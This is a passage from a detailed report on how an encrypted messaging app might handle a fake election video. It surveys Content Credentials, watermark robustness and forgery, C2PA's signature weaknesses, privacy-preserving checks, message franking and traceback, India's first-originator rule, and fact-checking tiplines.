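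Better training cannot settle which pictures a detector should flag. Von Stryk and Keuper count a photograph as real if a camera captured the scene, whatever processing the phone applied, but Yu and colleagues told the general-purpose models in their test to count AI enhancement as fake. More than 90% of photographs now come from smartphones, so if all AI processing made a picture synthetic, the synthetic share could rise from the 1% in the example to a majority. A detector that flagged all of these pictures would be correct under that definition, but a warning on most family photographs would tell people very little.

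A law could cover only changes that affect a picture's meaning, but detectors look mainly for signs of how the pixels were made. Yu and colleagues describe a case in which someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph of a storefront. According to a Chinese news report, somebody then submitted the edited picture as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared. Most of the pixels were unchanged, and none of the 24 models tested both accepted the original and flagged the edited version.

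## Tests of watermarks and signed metadata

Content Credentials and watermarks record a file's origin from the start, so a later check can give a much firmer answer than an AI-content detector. But on a messaging service, the record has to survive delivery to the recipient's phone, and the phone needs a way to read it.

### How Content Credentials work

Suppose that the tool behind the candidate video adds Content Credentials. The process has four steps.

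1. The tool writes a manifest, a block of metadata made up of statements called assertions. Under C2PA's implementation guidance, at least one assertion must record whether the tool created the file or opened an existing one. A tool that creates content must also give the source type, which for this video would be "trained algorithmic media", the standard's term for AI output.
2. The tool computes a cryptographic hash of the file's bytes and adds it to the manifest. This link between manifest and file is the hard binding. The tool may leave some parts of the file out of the hash, such as a location that the owner might want to delete later.
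3. The tool signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate connects the matching public key to the company, and a separate service can add a signed timestamp.
4. The recipient's phone checks the signature, the signer and the hash, as described earlier. It may also find out whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, for instance because somebody stole the key, but the specifications make this optional.

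A phone needs no secret information to check a credential's signature. It uses the same kind of check as it does for secure websites, so an encrypted app could read credentials without telling anyone.

A hard binding fails if a single protected byte changes, so the standard also allows soft bindings, which are watermarks or perceptual hashes that lead to a stored manifest. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) counted 53 soft-binding methods on C2PA's list in September 2026, 44 of them watermarks.

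### How a detector reads a watermark

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's watermark for images. An encoder slightly changes the pixels after the image is generated, and a decoder looks for the change. Because the encoder is separate from the generator, Google can use it with any image model. By 2025, Google had used it to mark more than ten billion images and video frames.

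In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) used Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta that hides 256 bits in an image. Its decoder produces 256 bits from any image, marked or not, and the program counts how many match the expected message. In an unmarked image, each bit matches essentially by chance, so about half match. The average match was 50.2% for 500 unmarked images and 99.9% for 500 marked ones. The lowest match for a marked image was 97.3%.

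The researchers set the threshold at 75%, or 192 of the 256 bits matching. If the bits of an unmarked picture behave like independent coin tosses, the number of matches has a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. A score of 192 is eight standard deviations above the mean, and an unmarked picture would reach it with a probability of about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Lowering the threshold detects more damaged watermarks and at first adds few false positives. Kazempourradi and colleagues required only 167 matches for the same watermark, which gives a theoretical false positive rate of about 6 in 10 million. At that rate, 990 million unmarked images a day would produce roughly 600 false positives. There would be more if the app looked for many different messages instead of one.

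These rates depend on the coin-toss assumption. No unmarked image in the benchmark came closer than 158 matches, but with just 85 test images, this result alone shows only that the false positive rate is probably below 4.2%.

Some detectors don't compare the bits they extract with an expected message. Adobe's TrustMark accepts any message that its error-correcting code can repair, and random bits are sometimes close enough to a valid message to be accepted. It reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of the unmarked images, depending on the version. The false matches disappeared when the researchers compared the same bits with an expected message.

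### What survives a messaging app

Content Credentials are usually stored inside the file, alongside the camera's record of time, place and device (EXIF data). According to *Durable Content Credentials*, a guide by the software company SoftwareSeni, WhatsApp and several social networks automatically remove the credentials along with all other metadata.

Much of the public information about individual apps comes from small websites such as GoWin Tools, StripEXIF (*Does WhatsApp Remove EXIF Data?*) and Tracemute, which sells privacy products to people who share photographs. These sites cover EXIF data in photographs, not Content Credentials or video, and they contradict one another on some points.

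| App and sending mode | What reportedly happens to the metadata |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp, as a photo | The app recompresses the picture and drops most of it |
| WhatsApp, as a document | All of it arrives |
| Signal, as a photo | The app removes it and recompresses the picture |
| Signal, as a file | Disputed: removed (GoWin Tools) or kept (StripEXIF) |
| Telegram, as a photo | Disputed: mostly removed (Tracemute) or inconsistent (StripEXIF) |
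| Telegram, as a file | All of it arrives |
| iMessage | The app keeps it, even when it shrinks a very large picture |

The iMessage row shows why keeping the metadata isn't enough. Once the app has shrunk a picture, it no longer matches the signed hash, so a checker will report a problem even if the picture is genuine. Credentials therefore survive best when the sender sends the file as a document, which few people do for an ordinary picture. The person who made the candidate video has a strong reason to send it as ordinary media instead.

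Watermarks do much better, because most of their hidden bits stay readable after compression that people barely notice. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested openly available watermarks by simulating common image processing. The cropped pictures below kept the middle half of the height and width, which is a quarter of the area.

| Image watermark | Bits read correctly after JPEG compression at quality 75 | Bits read correctly after cropping |
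|---|---|---|
| PixelSeal | 98.8% | 82.6% |
| Video Seal | 99.7% | 50.3% |
| TrustMark-Q | 100% | 51.0% |
| Watermark Anything | Over 99% | 96.4% |

A score near 50% means that the watermark has gone. Compression alone hardly affected any of the four, while cropping destroyed two of them.

Neither this benchmark nor the study by Nemecek and colleagues involved sending files through a messaging app, but one of the study's simulations was similar. It shrank pictures to 75% of their height and width, compressed them at JPEG quality 70 and enlarged them again. Every image still scored at least 90.6%. Telegram's compression was milder in the tests described earlier, so a strong watermark would probably survive in an ordinary Telegram photo. WhatsApp and Signal may compress differently.

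Detecting a watermark is easier than reading its message perfectly. After compression at quality 75, every PixelSeal image passed the 167-bit test, but the decoder recovered all 256 bits in only 31.8% of them. This matters if the message is a number used to look up a stored manifest, because any error makes the lookup fail. The TrustMark-Q decoder recovered its shorter, error-corrected message every time.

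The candidate video also has a soundtrack. AudioSeal, a watermark for sound, kept 99.7% of its bits after MP3 compression. When the researchers reduced the sound to telephone quality, one version of AudioSeal lost the watermark entirely and another kept it. The watermark's message has only 16 bits, enough for 65,536 values, so it could identify a tool but not give every recording its own number.

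The evidence on video is limited because the benchmark used only six clips, each two and a half seconds long. At their usual strength, PixelSeal and Video Seal kept about 98% of their bits after standard video compression, and the worst clip kept 92.2%. Both decoders recovered the complete message in four of the six clips. A stronger watermark survived better but changed the picture more.

Gowal and colleagues report that SynthID-O, a version of Google's watermark that partner companies can use, beat other published methods on picture quality and resistance to common changes. They compared the methods at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An app that used that setting on 990 million unmarked pictures a day would produce 990,000 wrong notices a day, so it would need a stricter threshold, which would miss more damaged watermarks.

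Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the same file could produce different watermark bits on the x86 processors common in servers and the ARM processors common in phones, because the two converted colours slightly differently. A borderline file might therefore pass on one device and fail on another.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Credentials that arrive intact may still fail to reveal tampering. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analyses versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the C2PA specifications and several products that use them. The specifications are meant to ensure that a conforming checker can detect tampering with the credentials and with the protected parts of the file. The researchers conclude that they ensure neither, partly because checkers don't have to find out whether an issuer has revoked a certificate. Anyone with a compromised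 key can then sign a fake that looks legitimate.

After someone showed that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's checkers still reported the signature as valid, while another company's checker reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation.

The researchers also replaced timestamps without detection and changed the location in a photograph from a Google phone, which had left the location outside the protected part of the file. Some credentials expired. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

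Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They accept that the underlying cryptography is sound. Golaszewski also acknowledges, in the announcement of a talk at his university, UMBC, that C2PA achieves the limited goal of making tampering with its assertions evident. A wrong timestamp matters less for a notice in a chat than it would in court, but a compromised key matters a great deal because all 300 members would see a trusted name on the candidate video.

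C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3 (January 2026), but version 2.4 (April) addressed none of the remaining concerns. Version 2.3 also added certificates that reflect how secure the signing device is, which Young and colleagues welcome. Golaszewski and colleagues reply, in effect, that C2PA relies largely on what makers report about themselves when it certifies their products.

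Checking whether a certificate has been revoked is especially awkward in an encrypted app. C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, and it permits only one method, asking an online service about a particular certificate. The service could then learn that someone at a certain internet address had just received a file signed with that certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues prefer lists of all revoked certificates, which a phone could download without revealing what it had received, but the specifications forbid such lists.

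#### When the credentials and the watermark disagree

Nemecek and colleagues produced 500 AI-generated images, each with two valid but contradictory marks, without breaking any cryptography. The watermark identified each image as synthetic, while the signed credentials recorded only an edit in a photo program. A public website for checking credentials labelled the same picture as AI-generated or as edited by a person, depending on which credentials came with it. Its only warning was that it did not recognise the issuer of the researchers' test certificate.

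The paper attributes this to a standard that does not require signers to disclose AI generation. C2PA's guidance does require a source type for newly created content, so the gap applies to files that a program opens and edits. Someone could omit the disclosure without meaning to deceive anyone if they retouched a generated picture after a messaging app had removed its original credentials.

A program that compared each image's watermark with its signed metadata found all 2,000 images in which the two contradicted each other, in a test set of 3,500, with no false alarms. This is a best case, because the researchers controlled both the signing and the detection and used one very robust watermark. If the watermark had not survived, only the misleading metadata would have been left as evidence.

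Young and colleagues, whose employer Microsoft helped found C2PA, would show the public a result only when the checker has a valid manifest, either from the file or recovered through a watermark. They would reserve weaker signals for forensic investigators. They don't think a conventional offline camera can provide high confidence, because its owner may be able to interfere with the signing, and they recommend building secure hardware into cameras.

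In a messaging app, this cautious policy would leave most pictures with no notice at all, because the manifest often doesn't arrive.

### Who holds the detector

Publishing a signature checker is harmless, but publishing a watermark detector can help attackers erase or forge the mark. A forged watermark on a real recording of the candidate would make it look fake.

Ko and Kim (2026), in *PP-Mark*, found that when attackers had full access to the detectors of six existing watermarks, their forged images passed every time. Keeping detectors secret probably helps less against removal than against forgery. Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks, and a public contest whose winning entry removed several kinds while preserving image quality.

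The detector has to run on the phone to keep the picture private. But a detector on a billion phones is effectively public, and the company can't limit how often people use it. If attackers defeat it, the company can switch to a new watermark for future images, but images already in circulation keep the old one.

Google keeps its detector on its own servers. In 2025, Gowal and colleagues described a verification service open only to trusted testers, and listed limits on the number of queries among the possible defences. OpenAI has a web page that reads both Content Credentials and SynthID watermarks, as a user's post on its forum shows (*Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*). People have to upload the picture to use it.

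Uploading the candidate video to the watermark company may be acceptable when one member of the group decides to check it. But if the app uploaded every picture automatically, the company would see the contents of private chats. The app might also have to send each picture to dozens of companies, since each of the 44 watermarks on C2PA's list needs its own detector.

Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens its detector to the public. These safeguards would presumably limit the damage from one successful attack, but they would not make a detector safe to publish.

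### Attempts to check in private

#### Proofs that replace a secret detector

Ko and Kim propose PP-Mark, a scheme that uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The image generator derives a watermark from its secret key and details of the job, including the prompt and the model. It then publishes a receipt, which proves that the watermark was derived from the key and belongs to that exact image. Anyone can verify the receipt, and an attacker without the key cannot make a valid one for a forged picture.

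The scheme's quick check takes 0.72 seconds and measures how closely the picture matches the expected watermark. Its full check also verifies the receipt. When attackers had complete access to the detector, 76% of their forgeries passed the quick check and none passed the full one.

The generator would need an estimated 17 seconds to issue each receipt. The receipt takes up 2.81 megabytes, often more than the picture a messaging app delivers. Compression is the bigger obstacle because the receipt covers the exact pixels. A recompressed copy can pass only the quick check, which most forgeries also passed.

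Even the quick check needs a public value specific to the image, which comes with the metadata that many apps discard. It also runs the image generator in reverse, so the phone would need a compatible model. PP-Mark is a research prototype for still images, tested on two versions of Stable Diffusion. Ko and Kim note that an ordinary signature is simpler and sufficient if people trust the signer and only want to confirm that an image is unchanged.

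#### Encrypted lookups

*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check pictures against a registry on a server without revealing them to the server. AI companies compute a perceptual hash of every image they generate, encrypt it and add it to the shared registry. To check a picture, the phone encrypts that picture's hash in the same way. The server compares the encrypted hashes without decrypting them. Several organisations must cooperate to decrypt the result, which reveals only whether the registry holds a close match.

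This method protects the picture and survives compression, but it is slow. A query against 1,000 entries took more than 100 seconds. On the fastest machine tested, a server with 56 virtual processors, one comparison took 137 milliseconds. At that rate, searching a million entries would take about 38 hours, and a real registry would need billions of entries. The work can be split across many machines, but someone would have to pay for them.

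The team concedes that the design may not be practical on a large scale. It suggests instead dividing the database among several organisations, which is faster but requires that they not collude. Apple's Wally system is another option. It searches only part of a database and hides real queries among fake ones, but loses some accuracy. With any of these designs, the server might still learn when a phone sent a query, and if the app sent one for every picture, the server would learn when the user received a picture.

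#### Checkers on the phone

Loth and colleagues proposed Origin Lens in 2026 as a privacy-first framework for mobile devices. It combines a check of signed provenance with AI detection. Nemecek and colleagues point out that it does not handle cases where valid credentials contradict a watermark.

Checking on the phone is the most mature of these approaches for signed credentials. Free software for reading and verifying them already exists, the calculations take little computing power, and publishing the checker reveals no secret to attackers. The check fails when a picture is sent through WhatsApp in the usual mode, because the picture arrives without its credentials. That leaves only the AI-content detector, with the error rates such detectors have on compressed pictures.

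### What provenance data reveals

Apps have good reasons to remove metadata. Tracemute describes a weekend photograph of children that carries the playground's exact location, the phone's serial number and a thumbnail from before the sender cropped out a face. Encryption hides these details from the messaging company but not from the other members of a 300-person group. Wild and Free Tools' *Does WhatsApp Remove EXIF Data from Photos?* describes the removal as a side effect of WhatsApp's compression. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, has also said that it removes locations to protect privacy.

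Content Credentials can carry the same kinds of information, and their signature makes it more convincing. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, describes C2PA as a framework for sharing detailed and automated data about media "and its creators". A manifest may record when and where a camera took a picture and how someone later edited it. Young and colleagues want verification websites to show, where possible, thumbnails of the images used in an edited file. That helps a viewer see what changed, but it could also expose a bystander whom the sender had removed.

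C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, strongly encourages software makers to let creators decide whether to include certain data. This protects people who know they have this choice. Removing data later is less reliable if the file has a soft binding such as a watermark, because the watermark may lead back to an older manifest that still contains the data. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* lists this among the risks to address.

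A record that names only the tool, such as "Made with a certain company's image generator", avoids most of these problems. It contains no location or personal name, and California's rule against stripping provenance data covers only impersonal data like this. But the hidden disclosure that California requires from toolmakers also includes the time and a unique identifier. These would mean nothing to group members, though the toolmaker might be able to match them to a customer's account, and a court or government could demand the customer's name.

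Watermarks are harder to escape than ordinary metadata because they survive the processing that removes it. A 256-bit watermark message can hold far more than the name of a tool. The person who shares a picture can't see what its watermark contains and, if the detector is secret, can't find out. A satirist with reason to fear the authorities might reasonably avoid any tool that adds such watermarks.

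Genuine photographs pose a different problem, because proving that a camera took a picture tends to identify the camera. *The Birthmark Standard* (Ryan, 2026) proposes a signature that hides each device among more than 1,000 others, with the record stored on a ledger run by press organisations. So far the system exists as a prototype on a hobbyist computer. It is meant to survive social media processing, but the record contains an exact hash of the pixels, so a copy recompressed by a messaging app would not match.

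### When there is no mark

Most files, real or synthetic, have no readable mark. Only 15 of 6,845 web images sampled in July 2026 carried a C2PA manifest, according to *C2PA content credentials*, a monitoring page run by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey from before the European and Californian rules took effect, in which 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-type labelling.

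The new rules should raise these shares among commercial tools but will have much less effect on open-weight models, because their users can leave the watermark out. Nemecek and colleagues, for example, switched off Stable Diffusion XL's built-in watermark so that it would not interfere with their experiment. Singhi and colleagues warn that if the program that adds a watermark is public, people can also use it to mark genuine photographs.

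The more often fakes of a given kind carry a mark, the more strongly a missing mark suggests that a video is real. Let *s* be the probability that a video is synthetic before anyone checks it for a mark, and *m* the share of such synthetic videos that would arrive on the phone with a readable mark. If real videos never carry the mark, the probability that an unmarked video is synthetic is *s*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *sm*).

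Suppose the members of the group think the candidate video is equally likely to be real or synthetic. If 90% of synthetic videos had readable marks, finding none would lower the probability that the video is synthetic from 50% to 9%. But the relevant share is for videos made to deceive voters, and the people who make them can choose an unmarked tool or remove the mark. If only 10% of those videos had readable marks, finding none would lower the probability only to 47%.

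A missing record would be suspicious only if everyone attached provenance data to everything, including genuine photographs, and every service preserved it (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, 2026). Until then, an app that treated unmarked files as suspect would cast doubt on most real pictures, and one that treated them as genuine would mislead users about fakes made by the most determined forgers.

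Susser and colleagues would rather use watermarks to estimate how much synthetic content circulates across a whole medium, much as epidemiologists test wastewater instead of individual patients. Missing marks matter less for that purpose because a rough total is still useful. But on an encrypted service, somebody would have to collect the results from people's phones, so the check would no longer be a local warning.

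## Reporting and tracing messages

The messaging company cannot view the candidate video, but any member of the group can show it to the company. Kamara and colleagues consider this kind of reporting compatible with end-to-end encryption. The company still has to decide whether to believe the report, because it has no readable copy of its own and screenshots are easy to fake.

### How message franking works

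Message franking is a cryptographic technique that lets a recipient prove to the service what a sender wrote. Facebook introduced it in 2016 for the encrypted chats in Messenger. Designs differ in detail, but most follow the outline given by Namavari and Ristenpart (2025), in *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*. With the candidate video, it would work like this:

1. The sender's phone picks a random key *k* and uses it to compute a commitment *C* from the video *m*. The commitment is a short string that fits only this video and this key, but looks random to anyone who lacks the key. The phone encrypts *m* and *k* and sends *C* alongside them, where the server can see it.
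2. The server computes a tag *T* from *C* and details such as the sender's account and the time, using a secret key that only the server holds. It sends *T* on with the message and need not keep a copy.
3. The recipient's phone decrypts the message and recomputes *C* from *m* and *k*. If the result differs from the *C* that arrived, the phone rejects the message.
4. If the recipient reports the video, her phone sends *m*, *k*, *C* and *T* to the company.
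5. The company recomputes *C* from the video and its key, then checks the tag. If both are correct, that account sent that video.

To frame the sender for a different video, a member would need either a key that makes that video fit a commitment the server has already tagged, or a forged tag for a new commitment. Cryptographers have proved that anyone who could do this could also break one of the scheme's standard components. This protection against framing is called receiver binding. Its counterpart, sender binding, means that a sender cannot send a message that the recipient's phone accepts but the recipient cannot report.

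Facebook's first version lacked sender binding. *Fast Message Franking* (Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, 2018) showed that a sender could send an abusive attachment that the recipient could see but not successfully report. Images and videos travel as attachments, so the flaw affected the files that synthetic media rules cover. Later designs have proofs that rule out this flaw.

Franking proves only that an account sent a file. It doesn't show who was holding the phone, who made the video, or whether the candidate really withdrew. If a member forwards the clip to her family and her brother reports it, the tag identifies her account.

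#### Deniability and what the service learns

Many encrypted apps are designed so that a recipient can be sure who sent a message but cannot prove it to anyone else. Franking removes this deniability towards the company, but Scheffler and Mayer note that it can survive towards anyone who lacks the company's key. The company could have produced the tag itself, so the tag doesn't prove to a newspaper or a hostile government who sent the message, though people may believe a screenshot without any cryptographic proof. Kamara and colleagues gave WhatsApp and Signal as examples of services that kept deniability and did not use franking.

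The company learns nothing new about a video's content before someone reports it. The phone picks a fresh key each time someone sends the video, so two copies have unrelated commitments. Even after a report gives the company the video and one key, the company cannot search past traffic for other copies because it lacks their keys.

A report often reveals more than the offending message. According to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I've Sent?*, reporting an account sent moderators the last five messages of the conversation on WhatsApp and the last 30 on Facebook Messenger. Signal and Matrix sent no message content, which protects the reporter's privacy but gives moderators little evidence to judge.

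### Reporting part of a conversation

Moderators need context, but ordinary franking verifies one message at a time. For example, one group member might write "Post the silliest fake you can find" and another might reply with a fake video of a candidate. If someone reports only the video, the joke looks like an attempt to deceive voters. Timestamps would not show that the request was left out, or whether the second member had received it before he posted.

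Namavari and Ristenpart's transcript franking scheme lets a user report any selection of messages and shows the moderator where the gaps are. In a two-person chat, the server counts the messages each person has sent and received, using four counters in total. Whenever a phone sends a message or confirms receiving a valid one, the server advances a counter and issues a tag that covers the message's commitment and the current counts. If a report contains a person's fourth and seventh messages, the moderator can see that two are missing between them. The counts also show which messages had reached a person before they sent a reply.

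Users can also report messages they sent, which earlier schemes did not allow. The server cannot check whether a sender's commitment matches the encrypted message, but the recipient's phone can, and its confirmation of receipt shows that the two match. The sender can therefore report the exchange without further help from the recipient.

Namavari and Ristenpart prove that an honest user can report any part of a conversation, even when the other person's app misbehaves. They also prove that a report cannot misstate the order of messages or hide an omission, even if both people in the chat conspire. The method also works for groups, with two counters per member, so the group of 300 would need 600. Storing the counters takes little space, but keeping them consistent across a large company's servers is awkward. A variant keeps the counters on the phones instead and relies on honest users to report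 any reuse of old tags.

The moderator learns how many messages the reporter left out, but not their contents. She may suspect that the missing request for silly fakes matters and ask for it, but the reporter can refuse.

### Tracing a forwarded message

A report identifies the last account to send the video, but an investigator usually wants the first. In 2019 Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart proposed a way to find it, called traceback. When somebody forwards a message, their phone creates an encrypted pointer to the copy they received, and the server stores it. The key to the pointer travels inside the encrypted message. When a recipient reports the message, their phone sends the platform the latest key, which decrypts one pointer and reveals the key to the one before, and so on back to the start of the chain. A second version of the scheme also traces the other branches, which identifies everyone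 who received the message.

The service has to record the sender, recipient and encrypted pointer of every message because it cannot know which one somebody will report. At an assumed 100 bytes per record, a service carrying 100 billion messages a day would add a manageable 10 terabytes daily. The records are sensitive because they preserve who wrote to whom, information the service might otherwise delete or never keep.

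Suppose someone in the group sends the candidate video to a journalist, who forwards it to a colleague to ask whether it is real, and the colleague's assistant reports it. The trace exposes the journalist, her source and the person who posted the video in the group, though none of them agreed to disclose anything. Kamara and colleagues reject tracing for this reason, although they accept message franking. In their example, a report from the thousandth person in a chain would reveal the 999 people before them. Tracing also fails the one-bit test, since the company learns that people who made no report had sent the same content.

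The trace may also not reach the person who made the video. Anyone who saves the clip and sends it as a new message, or brings it in from another app, starts a new chain and becomes its "source".

### India's first-originator rule

India's 2021 rules for online intermediaries require messaging services with more than five million registered users in the country to "enable the identification of the first originator" of a message when ordered to do so (Rule 4(2), quoted by the US digital rights group EFF). The order can come from a court or from an official with power to demand decryption, so it does not always need a judge's approval.

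The rule limits these orders to offences such as those against national security or public order, and sexual offences punishable by at least five years in prison. Authorities may not issue one if a less intrusive method would work, and the service need not hand over the contents of any message. If the originator is abroad, the rule treats the first person to send the message within India as the originator.

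That last provision could misidentify the source of the candidate video. If someone in another country made it and sent it to an Indian fact-checker, who then forwarded it to colleagues, the fact-checker would be the legal originator. Two strangers might also download the clip from the same website and each start a chain. Kamara and colleagues call the concept of an originator ambiguous. The video probably would not justify an order unless the authorities could connect it to something like public disorder.

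#### The government's case and the objections

The government argues the power is narrow. In a statement reported in Tech Observer's *WhatsApp moves Delhi High Court to challenge new IT rules* (2021), the ministry said tracing was for preventing and investigating "very serious offenses". The minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, said WhatsApp would keep working normally. In his view, companies could keep their encryption if they found a technical way to identify originators.

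To trace messages, officials suggested that the app could attach the originator's identity, in encrypted form, to every message, or that the service could keep a database of hashes of everything its users send. In the first method, somebody must hold the key to the identities, and every private message would carry a label created for one investigation. In the second, the company could find out who had sent any given picture, a weakness shared with the server-side matching described earlier.

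WhatsApp would have to redesign its app for either method. EFF explains that WhatsApp's server cannot distinguish a forwarded message from a new one, because only users' phones handle that information. WhatsApp objects that it would have to trace every message to trace one. This objection answers the government's main argument, since the safeguards restrict who can ask for a name but do not reduce what the service must collect beforehand.

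Access Now's *Indian Government defence of Information Technology Rules* (2021), a reply from an international digital rights group, adds that the rule fails the Indian Supreme Court's proportionality test because it would reduce everyone's privacy for a small chance of catching offenders, who could move to other apps. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Intermediary Rules Jeopardize the Security of Indian Internet Users*, Riana Pfefferkorn points out that police already have access to metadata, cloud backups and email, much of it readable.

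The prediction that offenders will leave the app is more convincing for organised criminals than for people spreading political fakes, who need the app that voters use. Tracing might therefore catch some careless propagandists, along with many people who merely forwarded the fake.

#### The court case

WhatsApp challenged Rule 4(2) in the Delhi High Court in May 2021. According to Oneindia's *Delhi HC asks Centre to respond to pleas by FB, WhatsApp*, the company asked the court to declare the rule unconstitutional and beyond the powers granted by the underlying statute, and to rule out criminal liability for not complying.

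At a Delhi High Court hearing in April 2024, the judges asked whether any other country had considered the issue. WhatsApp's lawyer, Tejas Karia, replied that no such rule existed anywhere, "not even in Brazil", according to Udayavani's *Delhi HC adjourns hearing on Facebook, WhatsApp pleas challenging IT rules* (2024). (Brazil's government had proposed one in 2020.) Maktoob Media's *We will leave India if told to break encryption* quotes the company as also arguing that day that "if we are told to break encryption, then WhatsApp goes". Karia later became a judge of the same court. In January 2026 the group of cases, listed under *Foundation for Independent Journalism v. Union of India* (2021), came before him and another judge, and they sent it to a bench without him.

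The court has not yet ruled. WhatsApp was still fighting the rule on 2 December 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rules, Gets December 31 Ultimatum* (2026). India is the app's largest market, with more than 500 million users. The same report describes a newer dispute over a requirement that the app stop working when someone removes the phone's SIM card. This requirement would probably make it easier to connect an account to a person, but it would not reveal who originated a message.

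Naregal (2026), in *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?*, turns to *Podchasov v. Russia*, where the European Court of Human Rights held in 2024 that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it would weaken encryption for all users. Indian judges need not follow the decision, and the government can reply that Rule 4(2) requires a name, not the contents of messages.

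### What users can verify about a hidden list

After one member reports the candidate video, the company could add the video's fingerprint to a list and look for other copies. If it used private hash matching, in which the company learns only about matches, users would have to trust the company about what is on the list.

*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, by Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), offers three cryptographic protocols that reduce this dependence, designed for lists of child abuse images. The first lets outside groups certify that they approve the list, and lets users confirm that the service is using the certified version. The second lets the service prove that a particular lawful item is not on the list without revealing what is. A campaign could ask for such a proof about a well-known protest photograph, for example. The third ensures that users eventually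 find out if their content produced a false match.

Users must still trust the groups that examined the entries, and a proof about one photograph does not cover photographs nobody asked about. The protocols also do not make the fingerprints more accurate. A hashing model with a hidden second purpose, like those described earlier, could work with an honestly certified list. The three researchers say that technology alone cannot settle whether people should trust the list or the system that uses it.

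These protocols are less necessary for a list of political fakes, since the company could publish the list, but a system in which the phone reports any match still fails the one-bit test.

### Who reports messages, and why

All of these reporting schemes depend on users being willing to report messages. To find out how users decide whether to report, Wang and colleagues interviewed 16 people who used encrypted apps, for 68 minutes on average. Eleven had reported a message before. The participants arranged cards to show where they thought a report went, then discussed hypothetical cases of harassment in which a report would also expose something personal, such as their political views.

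Participants weighed what a report would reveal against what it might achieve. Several were more willing to report a picture sent to a group than one sent in a private chat. One said that she could delete an unwanted picture from her own phone, but the rest of the group would still see it. Others saw little point in reporting someone who had already saved their photograph or home address.

Users wanted to give moderators just enough information to reach a decision, and would share more if the report was anonymous. Few worried about metadata, since they assumed the company already had it. Many trusted the company's moderators with private information more than volunteers in their own community, who might know them. But they thought volunteers understood the context better and had more time.

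These findings support giving users control over how much they disclose, as transcript franking would, but they don't show how common these attitudes are. The researchers recruited partly through online privacy forums, and only a few participants had reported harassment themselves. The study also cites a survey in which 47% of harassment victims did not report it. Those victims knew something was wrong, so people would probably report a convincing fake even less often.

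People can abuse reporting. Some platforms hide a post after many complaints until a moderator has looked at it, which gives organised groups a reason to complain about posts they dislike. Franking does not prevent this. If a rival's supporters reported the candidate's genuine speech, every report would pass the cryptographic check because she did send it.

### Tiplines

A tipline is an account, usually run by fact-checkers, to which people forward messages they are unsure about. People get an answer without accusing anyone, and the fact-checkers see material from private chats that they could not otherwise find. The fact-checkers learn who forwarded a message to them, but not where it came from.

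*Tiplines to Uncover Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) compares messages sent to a WhatsApp tipline during India's 2019 general election with messages from the same period in large public WhatsApp groups and on other social media. A significant share of the tips matched material circulating in those places, and the tipline covered the most popular items well. These items often reached the tipline before they appeared in the public groups. This suggests that tiplines can give early notice of fakes, although public groups may not resemble private chats and content sent to a tipline is not necessarily false.

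India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit checks suspected synthetic audio and video that people send it on WhatsApp in English, Hindi, Tamil or Telugu. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a coalition of Indian fact-checkers and publishers, launched the unit in March 2024, shortly before that year's general election. The unit's staff examine the files with detection software and consult outside forensic specialists when needed.

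This arrangement avoids several problems with running a detector inside the app. The unit can use software too large for a phone, keep its detector secret, and ask the candidate's office whether she has withdrawn. But it usually receives a compressed copy, and its answer goes first to the person who asked, not to the rest of the group.

### After the candidate video has spread

A successful report lets the company identify and suspend the account that posted the video. A group administrator may be able to delete the post for everyone. Neither step removes copies that members have already saved or forwarded.

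The report also has to come from someone who recognises the video as fake. A victim of harassment knows at once that a message is abusive, but a voter who believes the candidate has withdrawn has no reason to report the video or ask a tipline about it. She may even forward it to let her friends know.

Reporting works worst for convincing fakes in small groups. If a share *q* of recipients recognise a fake and a share *r* of those report it, the chance of at least one report from *n* recipients is 1 − (1 − *qr*)ⁿ, assuming that they decide independently. Suppose one in ten recipients recognises a fake video and one in twenty of those reports it. The chance of at least one report is then 78% in a group with 299 recipients, but about 4% in a family group with nine. If the video is so convincing that only one recipient in fifty recognises it as fake, the chance in the larger group falls to 26%.

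The candidate would know immediately that the video was false, but she is probably not in the group, so someone would have to send it to her. If she then reports the message in her own chat, the proof identifies the supporter who warned her. One of the 300 recipients in the group has to report the video to identify the account that posted it there.

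## Labels and warnings already in use

People have to suspect something before they report it, but labels and warnings are meant to help those who suspect nothing. WhatsApp has been introducing a label for AI-generated media, which does not cover private chats, and a warning about scams, which does not check pictures or video.

### WhatsApp's label for channels

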